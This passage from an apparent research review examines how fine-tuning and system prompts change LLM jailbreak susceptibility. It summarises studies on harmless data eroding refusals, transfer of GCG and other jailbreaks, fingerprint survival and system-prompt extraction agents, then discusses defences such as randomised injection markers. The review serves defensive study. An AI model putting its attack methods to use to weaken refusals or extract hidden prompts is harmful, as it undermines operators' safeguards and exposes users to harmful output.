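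An operator with a narrow task therefore runs less risk than one training a general assistant, but the pattern isn't dependable. All three GSM8K failures came from the same model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed also ended a median of 5 points apart, and as much as 26, so an operator that retrains on the same data with the same settings could end up with a noticeably less safe model.

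Refusals also weaken early in fine-tuning. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests rose 9 points in the first 200 examples and 22 points by the end.

LoRA weakens refusals less than full fine-tuning, but it may still weaken them a lot. Training on the three instruction datasets raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 0.7% to 34–59% with LoRA and to 54–84% with full fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues found a larger difference after training the same model on only 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning made 75% of its answers unsafe, compared with 2.4% for LoRA and 6.2% for the base model. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate rose to 45%, but on Qwen2.5-7B it reached only 9%, up from 7%.

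The results for full fine-tuning probably overstate the risk to real products, because it damaged the model too much for any operator to sell it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the fully fine-tuned Llama model's score fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples still scored 65%, so an operator could easily ship it without noticing that its refusals had weakened.

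### Unusual examples and uniform answers

Much of the damage from harmless fine-tuning can come from a small number of examples. Guan and colleagues searched the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for outliers, examples that would change the model's weights unusually strongly. Training Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 outliers from Dolly raised its average harmfulness score from 1.18 to 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5. Training on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised it to 3.47, close to the 3.55 produced by 100 deliberately harmful examples. Training on all of Dolly raised the score only to 1.61, and training on 100 random Dolly examples raised it to 1.21. An operator is unlikely to assemble a set of outliers by accident, but someone who wanted to weaken a model could get one through a filter that looks for harmful text.

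In this study, fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples barely weakened the model's refusals, whereas in Guo, Chen and colleagues' study it ruined them. The two teams used different base models and training settings, so the same number of harmless examples can do different amounts of damage.

Operators are more likely to weaken refusals accidentally by training on answers that share a uniform format. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 random Alpaca examples through OpenAI's service and then sent them harmful requests. The share of requests that succeeded rose from zero to 0.5% on GPT-4o and stayed at zero on GPT-4o-mini. But when the 1,000 harmless answers all followed the same point-by-point layout, the rate was 73% on GPT-4o and 75% on GPT-4o-mini. When the answers were written as poems, it was 5% and 6%. The researchers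 conclude that models overlearn a dominant feature of their training answers, often at the expense of safety, though this doesn't explain why the poems did so much less harm. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists generating content in a specific format among the things fine-tuning does best, so operators have innocent reasons to build uniformly formatted datasets.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by selecting 100 harmless examples that resembled one another. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on list-style questions from Alpaca raised its harmfulness score from 0% to 56%, and a similar cluster from Dolly raised it to 69%.

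Hsiung and colleagues suspected that safety training is easier to overwrite when its examples resemble the operator's data. To control the safety training, they started from raw Llama 2 models and trained them on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. Some models got the safety examples most similar to the later task, and others got the least similar. After fine-tuning, the models with similar safety data were up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful than the others. This effect is modest compared with that of the choice of task data, and operators seldom know what safety data a developer used. The finding is more useful to developers, whom Hsiung and colleagues advise to keep their safety data private. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes the similarity of the two datasets as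 a factor in its mathematical theory of what fine-tuning can preserve.

### Training a model out of unnecessary refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer such requests. They reworded 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests so that the base model would often refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs cut its refusals of the reworded requests from 34% to 2%. It also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, although the training data contained no such requests. On one standard set of harmful requests, the model's responses had an average harmfulness score of 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on harmful data. An automated screen for harmful content flagged none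 of the reworded examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless requests doesn't always weaken a model's refusals of harmful ones. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added alarming words to harmless requests, which made the base model refuse over 90% of them. A model fine-tuned on these requests failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests when the added words always came at the end, and 69% when they were scattered through the text. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position, but has to become less inclined to refuse in general if they could be anywhere.

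An operator might do something similar with good intentions. A computer security firm whose assistant keeps refusing legitimate questions about malware would naturally collect those questions and train the model to answer them. Wang, Hu and colleagues didn't test that case, but most of the harm in their experiments appeared only when more than 70% of the training examples were reworded, so a few such questions in a large dataset probably have little effect.

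Wang, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data barely affected Llama-3.1-8B, but every version of the model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca complied with at least a third of harmful requests. Wang and Hu's team used a cleaned copy of Alpaca, and the two studies used different judges. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

### Jailbreaks on fine-tuned models

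Almost all the figures so far are for plain harmful requests, though several of the papers call them "attack success rates" or "jailbreaks". A model that answers more of these requests may also be easier to jailbreak, but that has to be tested separately.

The most commonly cited figures come from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. Cisco used 250 prompts from a published jailbreak collection to compare Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It reported that the fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreak instructions as the original, and over 22 times as likely to give a harmful response.

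The first figure is a ratio of average scores. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how fully a model complied with the prompt, the adapted models averaged about 1.7 and the original 0.54. The second is an odds ratio. The adapted models gave responses with a harmfulness score above 1 (also out of 4) to between 26.4% and 27.6% of prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. That makes a harmful response about 17 times as likely. The number 22 comes from dividing the odds:

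(0.264 / 0.736) ÷ (0.016 / 0.984) ≈ 22

Seventeen times is still a large increase, but it comes from three versions of one small model released in 2023. Microsoft's researchers had also done much more than a light fine-tune to make these versions. They had continued the model's training on large collections of specialist text, mixed with general instructions. Cisco calls the original only "Llama-2-7B". Its low rate of harmful answers suggests it was the safety-trained chat model, and the comparison is fair only if the adapted versions started from the same one. Cisco also gives no results for the same requests without jailbreaks, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is specific to jailbreaks.

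Fine-tuning can make a model much easier to jailbreak, but it doesn't always. When Tan and colleagues ran a suffix search directly on their fine-tuned models, it succeeded about as often as on the base models. Their training was lighter than Microsoft's, and they used optimised suffixes, whereas Cisco used general jailbreaking techniques.

### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to include examples of refusals in the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca:

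| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
| --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% |
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Even the best mixture undid less than half of the damage, and doubling the number of safety examples from 500 to 1,000 didn't help.

Repairing the model afterwards worked much better in Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiments. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% in a model trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, although one version lost 11 points on a yes-or-no reading test. Such benchmarks may not show whether the repaired model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

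The 0% figure also applies only to plain requests. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that a model repaired with sample refusals may still comply when an optimised suffix is added to the request.

### Prompts and monitors at the time of use

Restoring safety through the system prompt would take less work, but there is little evidence that it works. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, refusals fell even though the system prompt stayed the same, but those prompts came with the datasets and weren't written for safety. Tan and colleagues tried a safety reminder, which only slightly weakened their purpose-built attack on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b.

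Forcing the answer to start with a stock apology had a stronger effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra safety training before being fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples. Unsafe answers fell from 86% to 35% on one version and from 60% to 2% on the other, with no retraining. But a product can't begin every answer with an apology, so the operator would first need a way to detect harmful requests.

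The classifiers that Cao and colleagues trained might catch harmful requests that a fine-tuned model no longer refuses, since they kept working after fine-tuning. An operator with access to the weights could run one on every incoming request. Their accuracy never fell below 97.7% on the researchers' own test requests, but they flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other collections, even in the base models. They would need much broader training before anyone could rely on them.

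### What providers check

Screening the training data, as OpenAI and Amazon do, can't solve this problem because the data contains nothing harmful, so the provider has to test the finished model. OpenAI scores each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit activity, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar system for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models on its Azure platform. Microsoft checks the data before training, holds simulated conversations with the finished model, and blocks it if harmful answers exceed a threshold that customers can't change.

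Such checks should catch the worst failures, but neither company says how many unsafe models get through. Microsoft's four listed categories are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The list omits malware and fraud, where Qi and colleagues saw some of the most consistent weakening. Both companies say they look for harmful output, but neither mentions trying jailbreaks. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

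The checks can also fail models wrongly. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed, although the same data and settings had passed before. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the check was at fault.

A text-only check may miss most of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model that accepts pictures. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, so their data was far from harmless. With their smallest LoRA adapter, the model's misalignment score on unrelated questions was about 1 out of 100 for text questions but 39 for questions with pictures. Further training on harmless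 data reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it.

An operator that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines gets none of these checks unless it runs them itself.

### When a blocked jailbreak is misleading

Fine-tuning can stop a particular jailbreak and still leave the model less safe. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7b stopped almost half of the working jailbreak suffixes. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, it made the model answer many more plain harmful requests. The two experiments produced separate models with different training settings, and Tan and colleagues' models kept refusing plain requests, so the two effects don't always occur together. But where they do, an attacker whose suffix fails can ask the question plainly, or try a different jailbreak on a model that is less likely to refuse. An operator that tests its new model only with old jailbreak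 suffixes could miss the weakened refusals.

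## Why some jailbreaks survive customisation and others do not

Fine-tuning stops some of GCG's suffixes but not others, although the same search produces them all. Most explanations of the difference are based on a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes from its input as it answers. On this account, a jailbreak works by pushing those numbers out of the region that leads to a refusal. It should also work on a second model if the push is strong and that model turns text into numbers in a similar way.

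### Strength on the source, similarity to the target

Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 attack prompts (33 jailbreak techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured a prompt's strength as its average score over ten answers from the source model.

They measured similarity on harmless text. Each model read the same 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, and the researchers recorded its internal state at the end of each one, four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest internal states. Pairing each instruction with its 100 neighbours gives one set of pairs for each model, G and G′, and

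similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If the two lists for a typical instruction share 50 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Identical lists give 1. The instructions are harmless, so the measure doesn't simply reflect whether two models refuse the same requests.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer by this measure, so high similarity seems to be enough for jailbreaks to carry over. It isn't necessary, though, because some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

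The link between how similar two models are and whether jailbreaks carry over between them is only a correlation. Similar models often come from the same developer, so they may also have had similar safety training, and that training could be what makes jailbreaks carry over.

### Making one model resemble another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself matters by making one model more similar to another. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. The data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, but it included 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to keep the training from weakening its tendency to refuse.

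The researchers did this with three pairs of models, with the two models in each pair coming from different families. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours per instruction. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, whether they came from the existing collection of prompts or were suffixes newly optimised on the student.

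The teacher never changed, so a weaker target can't explain the improvement. The student also never saw which harmful requests the teacher answers. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, though it covers only three pairs with one training setup each. Distillation also changes a student's style and word choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the measured similarity. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two differed because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

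A fine-tuned product starts as an exact copy of its base model, with a similarity of 1. Light training on a bank's call transcripts probably leaves the two much more similar than the pairs in the main experiment, which rarely scored above 0.5. If so, many of the base model's jailbreaks should still work on the product. A product trained on answers from another company's model might also pick up some of that model's weaknesses.

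The measure is less useful for the most common kind of product, which customises a model only through its system prompt. Two such deployments of the same model have the same weights, so they score 1 on these bare instructions, even though a jailbreak may work on one and fail on the other. Researchers would have to measure the internal states with each system prompt in place to capture that difference.

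### Pushing a request away from refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined how a jailbreak suffix changes the internal state of a small Qwen model. It measured this along a "refusal direction", the average internal state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Harmful requests scored high along this direction, even with a random suffix added, but the jailbreak suffix lowered their scores to about the level of harmless requests.

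Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this push predicts transfer. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Let v be the refusal direction, a the internal state for a request alone, and a′ the state with a suffix added. Then

push = a · v − a′ · v

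Suffixes with a larger push away from the refusal direction carried over more often. Requests that scored lower along that direction to begin with were also easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect that varied between models. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a more easily jailbroken Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on the Llama model. This is expected if getting past the stricter model takes a stronger suffix. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning that weakens refusals. If a harmful request starts closer to the point where the model complies, a weaker suffix can be enough.

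### Predicting which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mostly preserves these internal states, the base model's states should indicate which jailbreaks will survive. Tan and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. The classifier's only input was the base model's states, and it made predictions for a version of Llama-2-7b that was not used to train it.

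Accuracy rose through the model's layers and levelled off at about 75% from roughly the 15th layer. It stayed near 75% when the unseen version was fine-tuned on school maths and the others on unrelated tasks. Tan and colleagues suggest that safety training occupies a small part of a model's internal space, that harmless fine-tuning leaves this part largely intact, and that the jailbreaks that carry over push the model out of it.

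Whether 75% accuracy is impressive depends on which prompts the classifier had to sort. About 54% of the GCG suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7b survived fine-tuning, so always predicting survival would be right about 54% of the time for those suffixes. But the researchers' labels also count a prompt that fails on the base model as one that doesn't carry over. If the data included as many of those prompts as GCG usually produces, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time, and the classifier would be no better than that.

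The attack that Tan and colleagues built from these classifiers is more convincing. In one comparison, it used the same kind of search as GCG and succeeded on 57% of requests across the five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b, compared with 24% for GCG on the base model and 47% for GCG run directly on the fine-tuned versions. Some of the gain may come from breaking the base model more often, but it's hard to see how the attack could beat a search on the target itself unless the base model's internal states held useful information about the fine-tuned versions.

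### Separate weaknesses for separate attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence that jailbreaks do not all exploit the same weakness, so an operator that tests its product with one kind of attack may not be able to generalise to the others. The team collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, ran them on five open-weight models, and trained classifiers to predict success from each model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

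When the training data included every jailbreak method, the classifier's accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then tested it on each of the ten most successful methods after leaving that method out of the training data. Average accuracy for linear classifiers fell to between 41% and 64% on four models. It stayed high only on Ministral-8B, at 79%, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning.

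The features that the classifiers detected still affect behaviour. Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' internal states in the direction that a non-linear classifier associated with successful jailbreaks, and compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41% on average. Shifting the states the opposite way cut it to 5%. The same intervention with linear classifiers had a weaker effect, raising compliance to 28% and cutting it to 15%. A single refusal direction is therefore probably too simple to explain jailbreaks in general, even if it explains GCG suffixes fairly well. Kirch and colleagues accept that a universal feature might exist that their classifiers missed.

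This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' result, because their classifier had to generalise from one fine-tuned version to another with the same kind of attack, while Kirch's had to generalise between attacks on the same model. A base model may have many separate weaknesses and pass most of them on to its fine-tuned versions. An operator whose product blocks an optimised suffix therefore has little reason to expect it to block a role-playing scene too.

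### Evidence from model fingerprints

A company that publishes a model can use fingerprinting to check whether another company's product runs on it. The company finds prompts that make the original model respond unusually, then checks whether the product responds in the same way. Some fingerprinting methods find these prompts with the same search as GCG but target a harmless response, so their results show how well optimised prompts survive customisation when the model has no reason to refuse.

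LLMPrint, a method from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses 300 prompts that ask for a random word. Each ends in a suffix that makes the original model slightly more likely to answer with one chosen word than another, such as one of two animals. The researchers sent the prompts to variants of five open-weight models and counted how many of the 300 preferences matched. A variant passed if it had clearly more matches than unrelated models do. These are the combined results:

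| Variants of the five models | Number tested | Recognised using word probabilities | Recognised using answers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further-trained | 463 | 95% | 92% |
| Quantised (weights stored in fewer bits) | 230 | 93% | 89% |

No test falsely flagged more than 1.5% of unrelated models. Hu and colleagues chose popular variants from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so these results reflect training by many separate developers. They complement Tan and colleagues' experiments, in which one team trained every version. Some of the originals, including Meta's Llama-3-8B, were raw models with no safety training, so their descendants may have changed more than an operator's fine-tune normally does.

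However, recognising a model from 300 prompts is much easier than getting one particular prompt to work. On average, descendants differed from the original on 40% of the prompts, compared with 86% for unrelated models. An individual prompt therefore kept its effect about 60% of the time, which is closer to the 46% of working GCG suffixes that survived in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The 60% is fairly high considering that LLMPrint deliberately keeps each preference slight so that unrelated models won't share it.

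The descendants that LLMPrint missed had often changed a lot. Those of Mistral-7B had lost about 20 percentage points on their worst of three general-ability tests. But those of a small DeepSeek model had lost only five or six points by the same measure, so a large loss of ability doesn't explain every miss.

An earlier fingerprint was much more fragile. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) optimised suffixes that make a model give one particular number when asked for a random one. With four-digit numbers, the suffixes worked 95% to 100% of the time on the three models they were made for. A suffix that worked on the 7-billion-weight version of a model never worked on the 13-billion-weight version. Some changes to the system prompt also broke the fingerprint on Llama-2-7b-chat, even though the weights were the same.

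TRAP could barely distinguish a model's further-trained descendants from unrelated models when Hu and colleagues compared it with their own method. It flagged 60% of Llama-3-8B's descendants and 50% of unrelated models. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 65% and 57%. Gubri and colleagues had found that TRAP gave false alarms less than 1% of the time, so the two teams probably used different rules for what counts as a match.

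The contrast between the two methods helps explain which optimised strings are fragile. TRAP needs the model to produce an exact number, while LLMPrint needs only a slight preference between two words and can tolerate many failures. Most jailbreaks fall between the two, because the model has to produce a long harmful answer but can word it in many ways.

Gubri and colleagues also found that a suffix transfers better to other models when its content means something. They normally banned digits and number words from the search. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7b-chat got other models to give the target number 0.1% of the time with this ban and 3.8% of the time without it. One suffix for the target 4713 contained a garbled "forty seven", and an unrelated model reliably produced the number. Any model that has learned English can use a hint like that, which may help explain why AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks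 survived fine-tuning more often than GCG's suffixes did.

### A simple model of survival

A simple mathematical model ties many of these findings together. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let m be an attack's margin on the base model, meaning how far it pushes the model past the point where it stops refusing. The margin is positive if the attack works and negative if it fails. Customisation shifts the margin by a random amount that follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attack then works on the deployment with probability

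Φ((m + μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A positive μ means that customisation has weakened refusals, and a negative μ means that it has strengthened them. A larger σ means that its effects vary more from one attack to another.

| Customisation | Fails on the base model (m = −1) | Barely works (m = 0.5) | Works easily (m = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
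| No overall effect on refusals (μ = 0, σ = 1) | 16% | 69% | 98% |
| Weaker refusals (μ = 0.5, σ = 1) | 31% | 84% | 99% |
| Stronger refusals (μ = −1, σ = 1) | 2% | 31% | 84% |
| More varied effects (μ = 0, σ = 2) | 31% | 60% | 84% |

In the first row, customisation stops almost a third of the attacks that barely worked but hardly any of the strong ones. This matches Tan and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7b, where 54% of GCG's working suffixes and 80% of the purpose-built attack's jailbreaks survived. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, those rates correspond to margins of about 0.1 and 0.8.

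The second row shows how a product can block some old jailbreaks and still be easier to break than the base model. Suppose 50 attacks have a margin of 0.5 and another 50 have a margin of −1, so only the first 50 work on the base model. After fine-tuning that weakens refusals, about 42 of the first group and 15 of the second work, or 57 in total. Testing only the original 50 would suggest that fine-tuning had stopped eight jailbreaks, and would miss the 15 new ones. Park and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this with the creative writing coach's system prompt.

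The model also explains why jailbreaks transfer between system prompts more easily in one direction than the other. On GPT-3.5, 14% of the jailbreaks found with no system prompt worked under the long safety prompt, while 91% of those found under the long prompt worked without it. Both figures fit the model if jailbreaks have a margin of about 0.1 under the prompt they were found with and the long prompt lowers that margin by about 1.2, with σ = 1.

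Two adjustable numbers can always fit two results, so a third result is a fairer test of the model. Of the jailbreaks found with no system prompt, 17% worked under the short prompt, which implies that the short prompt shifts the margin by about 1.1. The model then predicts that 60% of the jailbreaks found under the long prompt will work under the short one. The actual figure was 84%, so the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

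### Where the simple model fails

The model predicts that if customisation has no overall effect on refusals, every working jailbreak has at least an even chance of surviving. But on five of Tan and colleagues' eight base models, fewer than half of GCG's working suffixes survived fine-tuning. GCG worked about as often when the researchers ran it directly on the fine-tuned versions as it did on the base models, so stronger refusals don't explain the result. Fine-tuning must have made the original suffixes less effective on average without weakening attacks in general.

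This is probably because the search tries a great many strings and keeps the ones that do best on one exact model, so it tends to favour strings that benefit from accidental details of that model's weights. Almost any change removes some of those accidental advantages. Chance successes on the base model would have a similar effect.

The system-prompt results for Llama-2-7b-chat show the same problem more clearly. Only 7% of jailbreaks survived adding the long prompt, and only 36% survived removing it. If the two changes were equal and opposite shifts, fitting both numbers would require a margin of about −0.9, but the margin cannot be negative because all the jailbreaks had worked before the change.

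Searching longer for an attack can make it succeed by a wider margin on the base model but less likely to work on other models. Gubri and colleagues searched for 1,500 steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG work, and give this overfitting as one reason their suffixes worked on only one model. Angell and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a fixed collection of prompts in their main experiment, so a high score was more likely to reflect a generally strong jailbreak.

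The predictions are also wrong for very large changes. As σ grows, the predicted success rate of every attack approaches 50%, but in Lin and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7b avoided a refusal only 1.4% of the time on a different model, Llama-2-13b. The predictions are similarly wrong for the vision-language models, where fine-tuning the vision encoder removed the effect of ordinary jailbreak pictures entirely instead of shifting it slightly.

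An operator may also change a model with a specific attack in mind, so the shift isn't random. Hu and colleagues used LoRA training to try to erase LLMPrint's fingerprint from variants of Llama-3-8B. The test no longer recognised any of the variants after training on the fingerprint's exact prompts and word pairs, but it still recognised 97% after training on new prompts made from only a general description of the method.

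Filters also sit outside the model and can stop a prompt before the model reads it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that rejects text to which a small language model assigns very low probability. It caught almost all of the optimised prompts from RoFL, a fingerprint designed to survive fine-tuning, and rejected few ordinary messages. The same kind of filter made no difference to Tan and colleagues' purpose-built attack on any of the four base models tested, because the attack's prompts read more like natural text. An attack's margin on the base model does not indicate whether it will pass such a filter.

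The margin measures how close the model is to refusing, so it doesn't show whether a jailbreak works when a system prompt changes the task. A jailbreak could stop a database assistant from refusing and still produce only a query that is useless to the attacker. By the margin, this would count as a success. To get a harmful answer, the attacker would also have to make the model abandon its task, which a jailbreak developed on the base model never had to do.

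## Varying deployments on purpose as a defence

In most experiments so far, deployments differed because operators were building different products, and any protection was a side effect. An operator could also deliberately vary its system prompt or, if it has the weights, alter those too, so that a jailbreak developed on the base model or another company's product no longer works.

Blocking old jailbreaks is an easy test for a defence to pass, since rewording a system prompt was enough to do it on some models. A deliberate defence is much more useful if it also works against attackers who know about it and adapt.

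### Searching for a resistant system prompt

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?*, the 2024 study that moved jailbreaks between system prompts, also searched for system prompts that block more jailbreaks. The researchers started with 20 variations on their long safety prompt. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 new prompts by rewording old ones, merging pairs of them, or both. The researchers then kept the 20 prompts that let through the fewest of 200 stored jailbreaks. After the last round, they tested the remaining prompts on 700 other jailbreaks.

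| Model | Best prompt made by rewording alone | Best prompt made with merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 38.0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7b | 84.7% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna-13b | 48.7% | 41.4% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. The researchers picked the winners by their scores on the same 700 jailbreaks, which makes them look slightly better than they are, but the improvement on the first three models is still large. On GPT-3.5, 26% of the jailbreaks found under the other two prompts had worked against the original long prompt.

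But all 700 jailbreaks came from searches under other prompts, and nobody ran a new search against the winning prompts. Such a search would probably find some working jailbreaks, since one under the original long prompt had found 300 on every model. The researchers also didn't check how the models answered harmless requests, so a prompt that made a model refuse everything would have received the best score, zero.

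Operators can probably reword a good defence prompt without losing much protection. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) compared seven versions of one defence prompt on ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, and they performed about equally well on average. But the averages don't show whether the same jailbreaks got past all seven versions, which is what matters for stopping jailbreaks from spreading between deployments.

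### Prompts that change with every request

An operator can also change part of the prompt for each request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, did this for an agent that summarises text. Their program puts the user's text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knew the markers could write text that seems to end the user's section and begin a new instruction, so the program picks a pair at random from a list each time.

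Suppose the list has n pairs, a correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with a wrong guess succeeds with average probability p. An attacker who has the whole list then succeeds on each attempt with probability

1/n + p(n − 1)/n

The researchers' list had 84 pairs of markers, and an attack had at most a 5% chance of working without the right pair. Together, these give an attacker at most about a 6% chance of success per attempt, or roughly one success in every 16 attempts if attempts are independent. A longer list would barely help, because lucky guesses contribute only 1.2 percentage points of that risk. The rest comes from attacks that work without the right markers.

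In tests with 1,200 attacks based on 12 known methods, the success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. The 6% figure for an attacker who knows the list was calculated, not measured.

An attacker can reuse a leaked marker, because the program will eventually pick it again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with markers generated afresh for each request, so a leaked pair doesn't help with the next request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate of one attack fell from 88% to 38%, and that of another from 87% to 13%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first attack's rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance.

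Unpredictability probably doesn't explain these improvements. The attack texts were fixed in advance and no markers leaked during the tests, so an attacker had nothing to reuse. The new markers may have worked better because they were clearer. They were long and labelled "BEGIN" and "END", a style that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues had found especially effective. Fresh markers should matter most against an attacker who learns a pair and tries to exploit it, which Dorzhiev and Liu didn't test.

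Both studies tested prompt injections, and the method suits products that treat the user's text only as data. A chatbot has to follow the user's instructions, so marking where they begin and end doesn't stop the user from asking for something harmful.

Other defences change more slowly. *EvoDefense* (2026) describes one that refines its strategy using feedback from earlier exchanges. On seven models, it beat previous defences that work without access to the weights.

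### Why a secret prompt is weak protection

An unusual system prompt protects a product best if attackers don't know what it says. But the model processes that prompt along with every user's message, and attackers can often get the model to repeat it. In Ogundoyin and colleagues' study, a single fixed request revealed the system prompts of 93% of custom GPTs.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extracts system prompts automatically. It has 28 strategies, learns which ones work on a given model, and makes up to 20 attempts. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the answers from different attempts agreed closely. By that measure, the agent succeeded on all 41 models they tested. Extraction took an average of 4.8 conversational turns on closed models and 1.3 on fine-tuned models from the open-source community.

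Agreement between answers doesn't prove they are accurate, because a model could invent the same plausible prompt every time. About 27% of the models also misidentified their own developer, so some of what they revealed was wrong. The researchers could check one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against text recovered from its software package. The extracted prompt was very close in meaning, scoring 0.94 out of 1 for similarity.

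Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helped very little. In tests on four models with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt made the extracted text only 6% less similar to the original, and one that also described the likely attacks made it 18% less similar. Operators can screen messages for extraction attempts, but according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), checking one message at a time works mainly on crude requests and less well when an attacker adapts over several messages.

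The damage from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that allows detailed answers in an educational context. An attacker who reads it knows to claim that context. But in Park and colleagues' experiments, knowing a personality prompt in advance barely helped.

Some defences depend on secrecy. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that puts a secret phrase in the system prompt to trigger safe behaviour, assuming users can't see it. The extraction results make that assumption risky, so an operator would do better to write its prompt as if attackers will read it.

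### Changing the weights with a secret key

A secret in the weights is harder to extract, because a user can't get it by asking the model. Tan and colleagues designed a defence for operators that fine-tune an open-weight model themselves. Before fine-tuning, the operator uses a secret key to change many weights in its copy of the base model. This change is meant to leave every answer the same. The operator then fine-tunes the model as usual and keeps the key and the resulting weights private.

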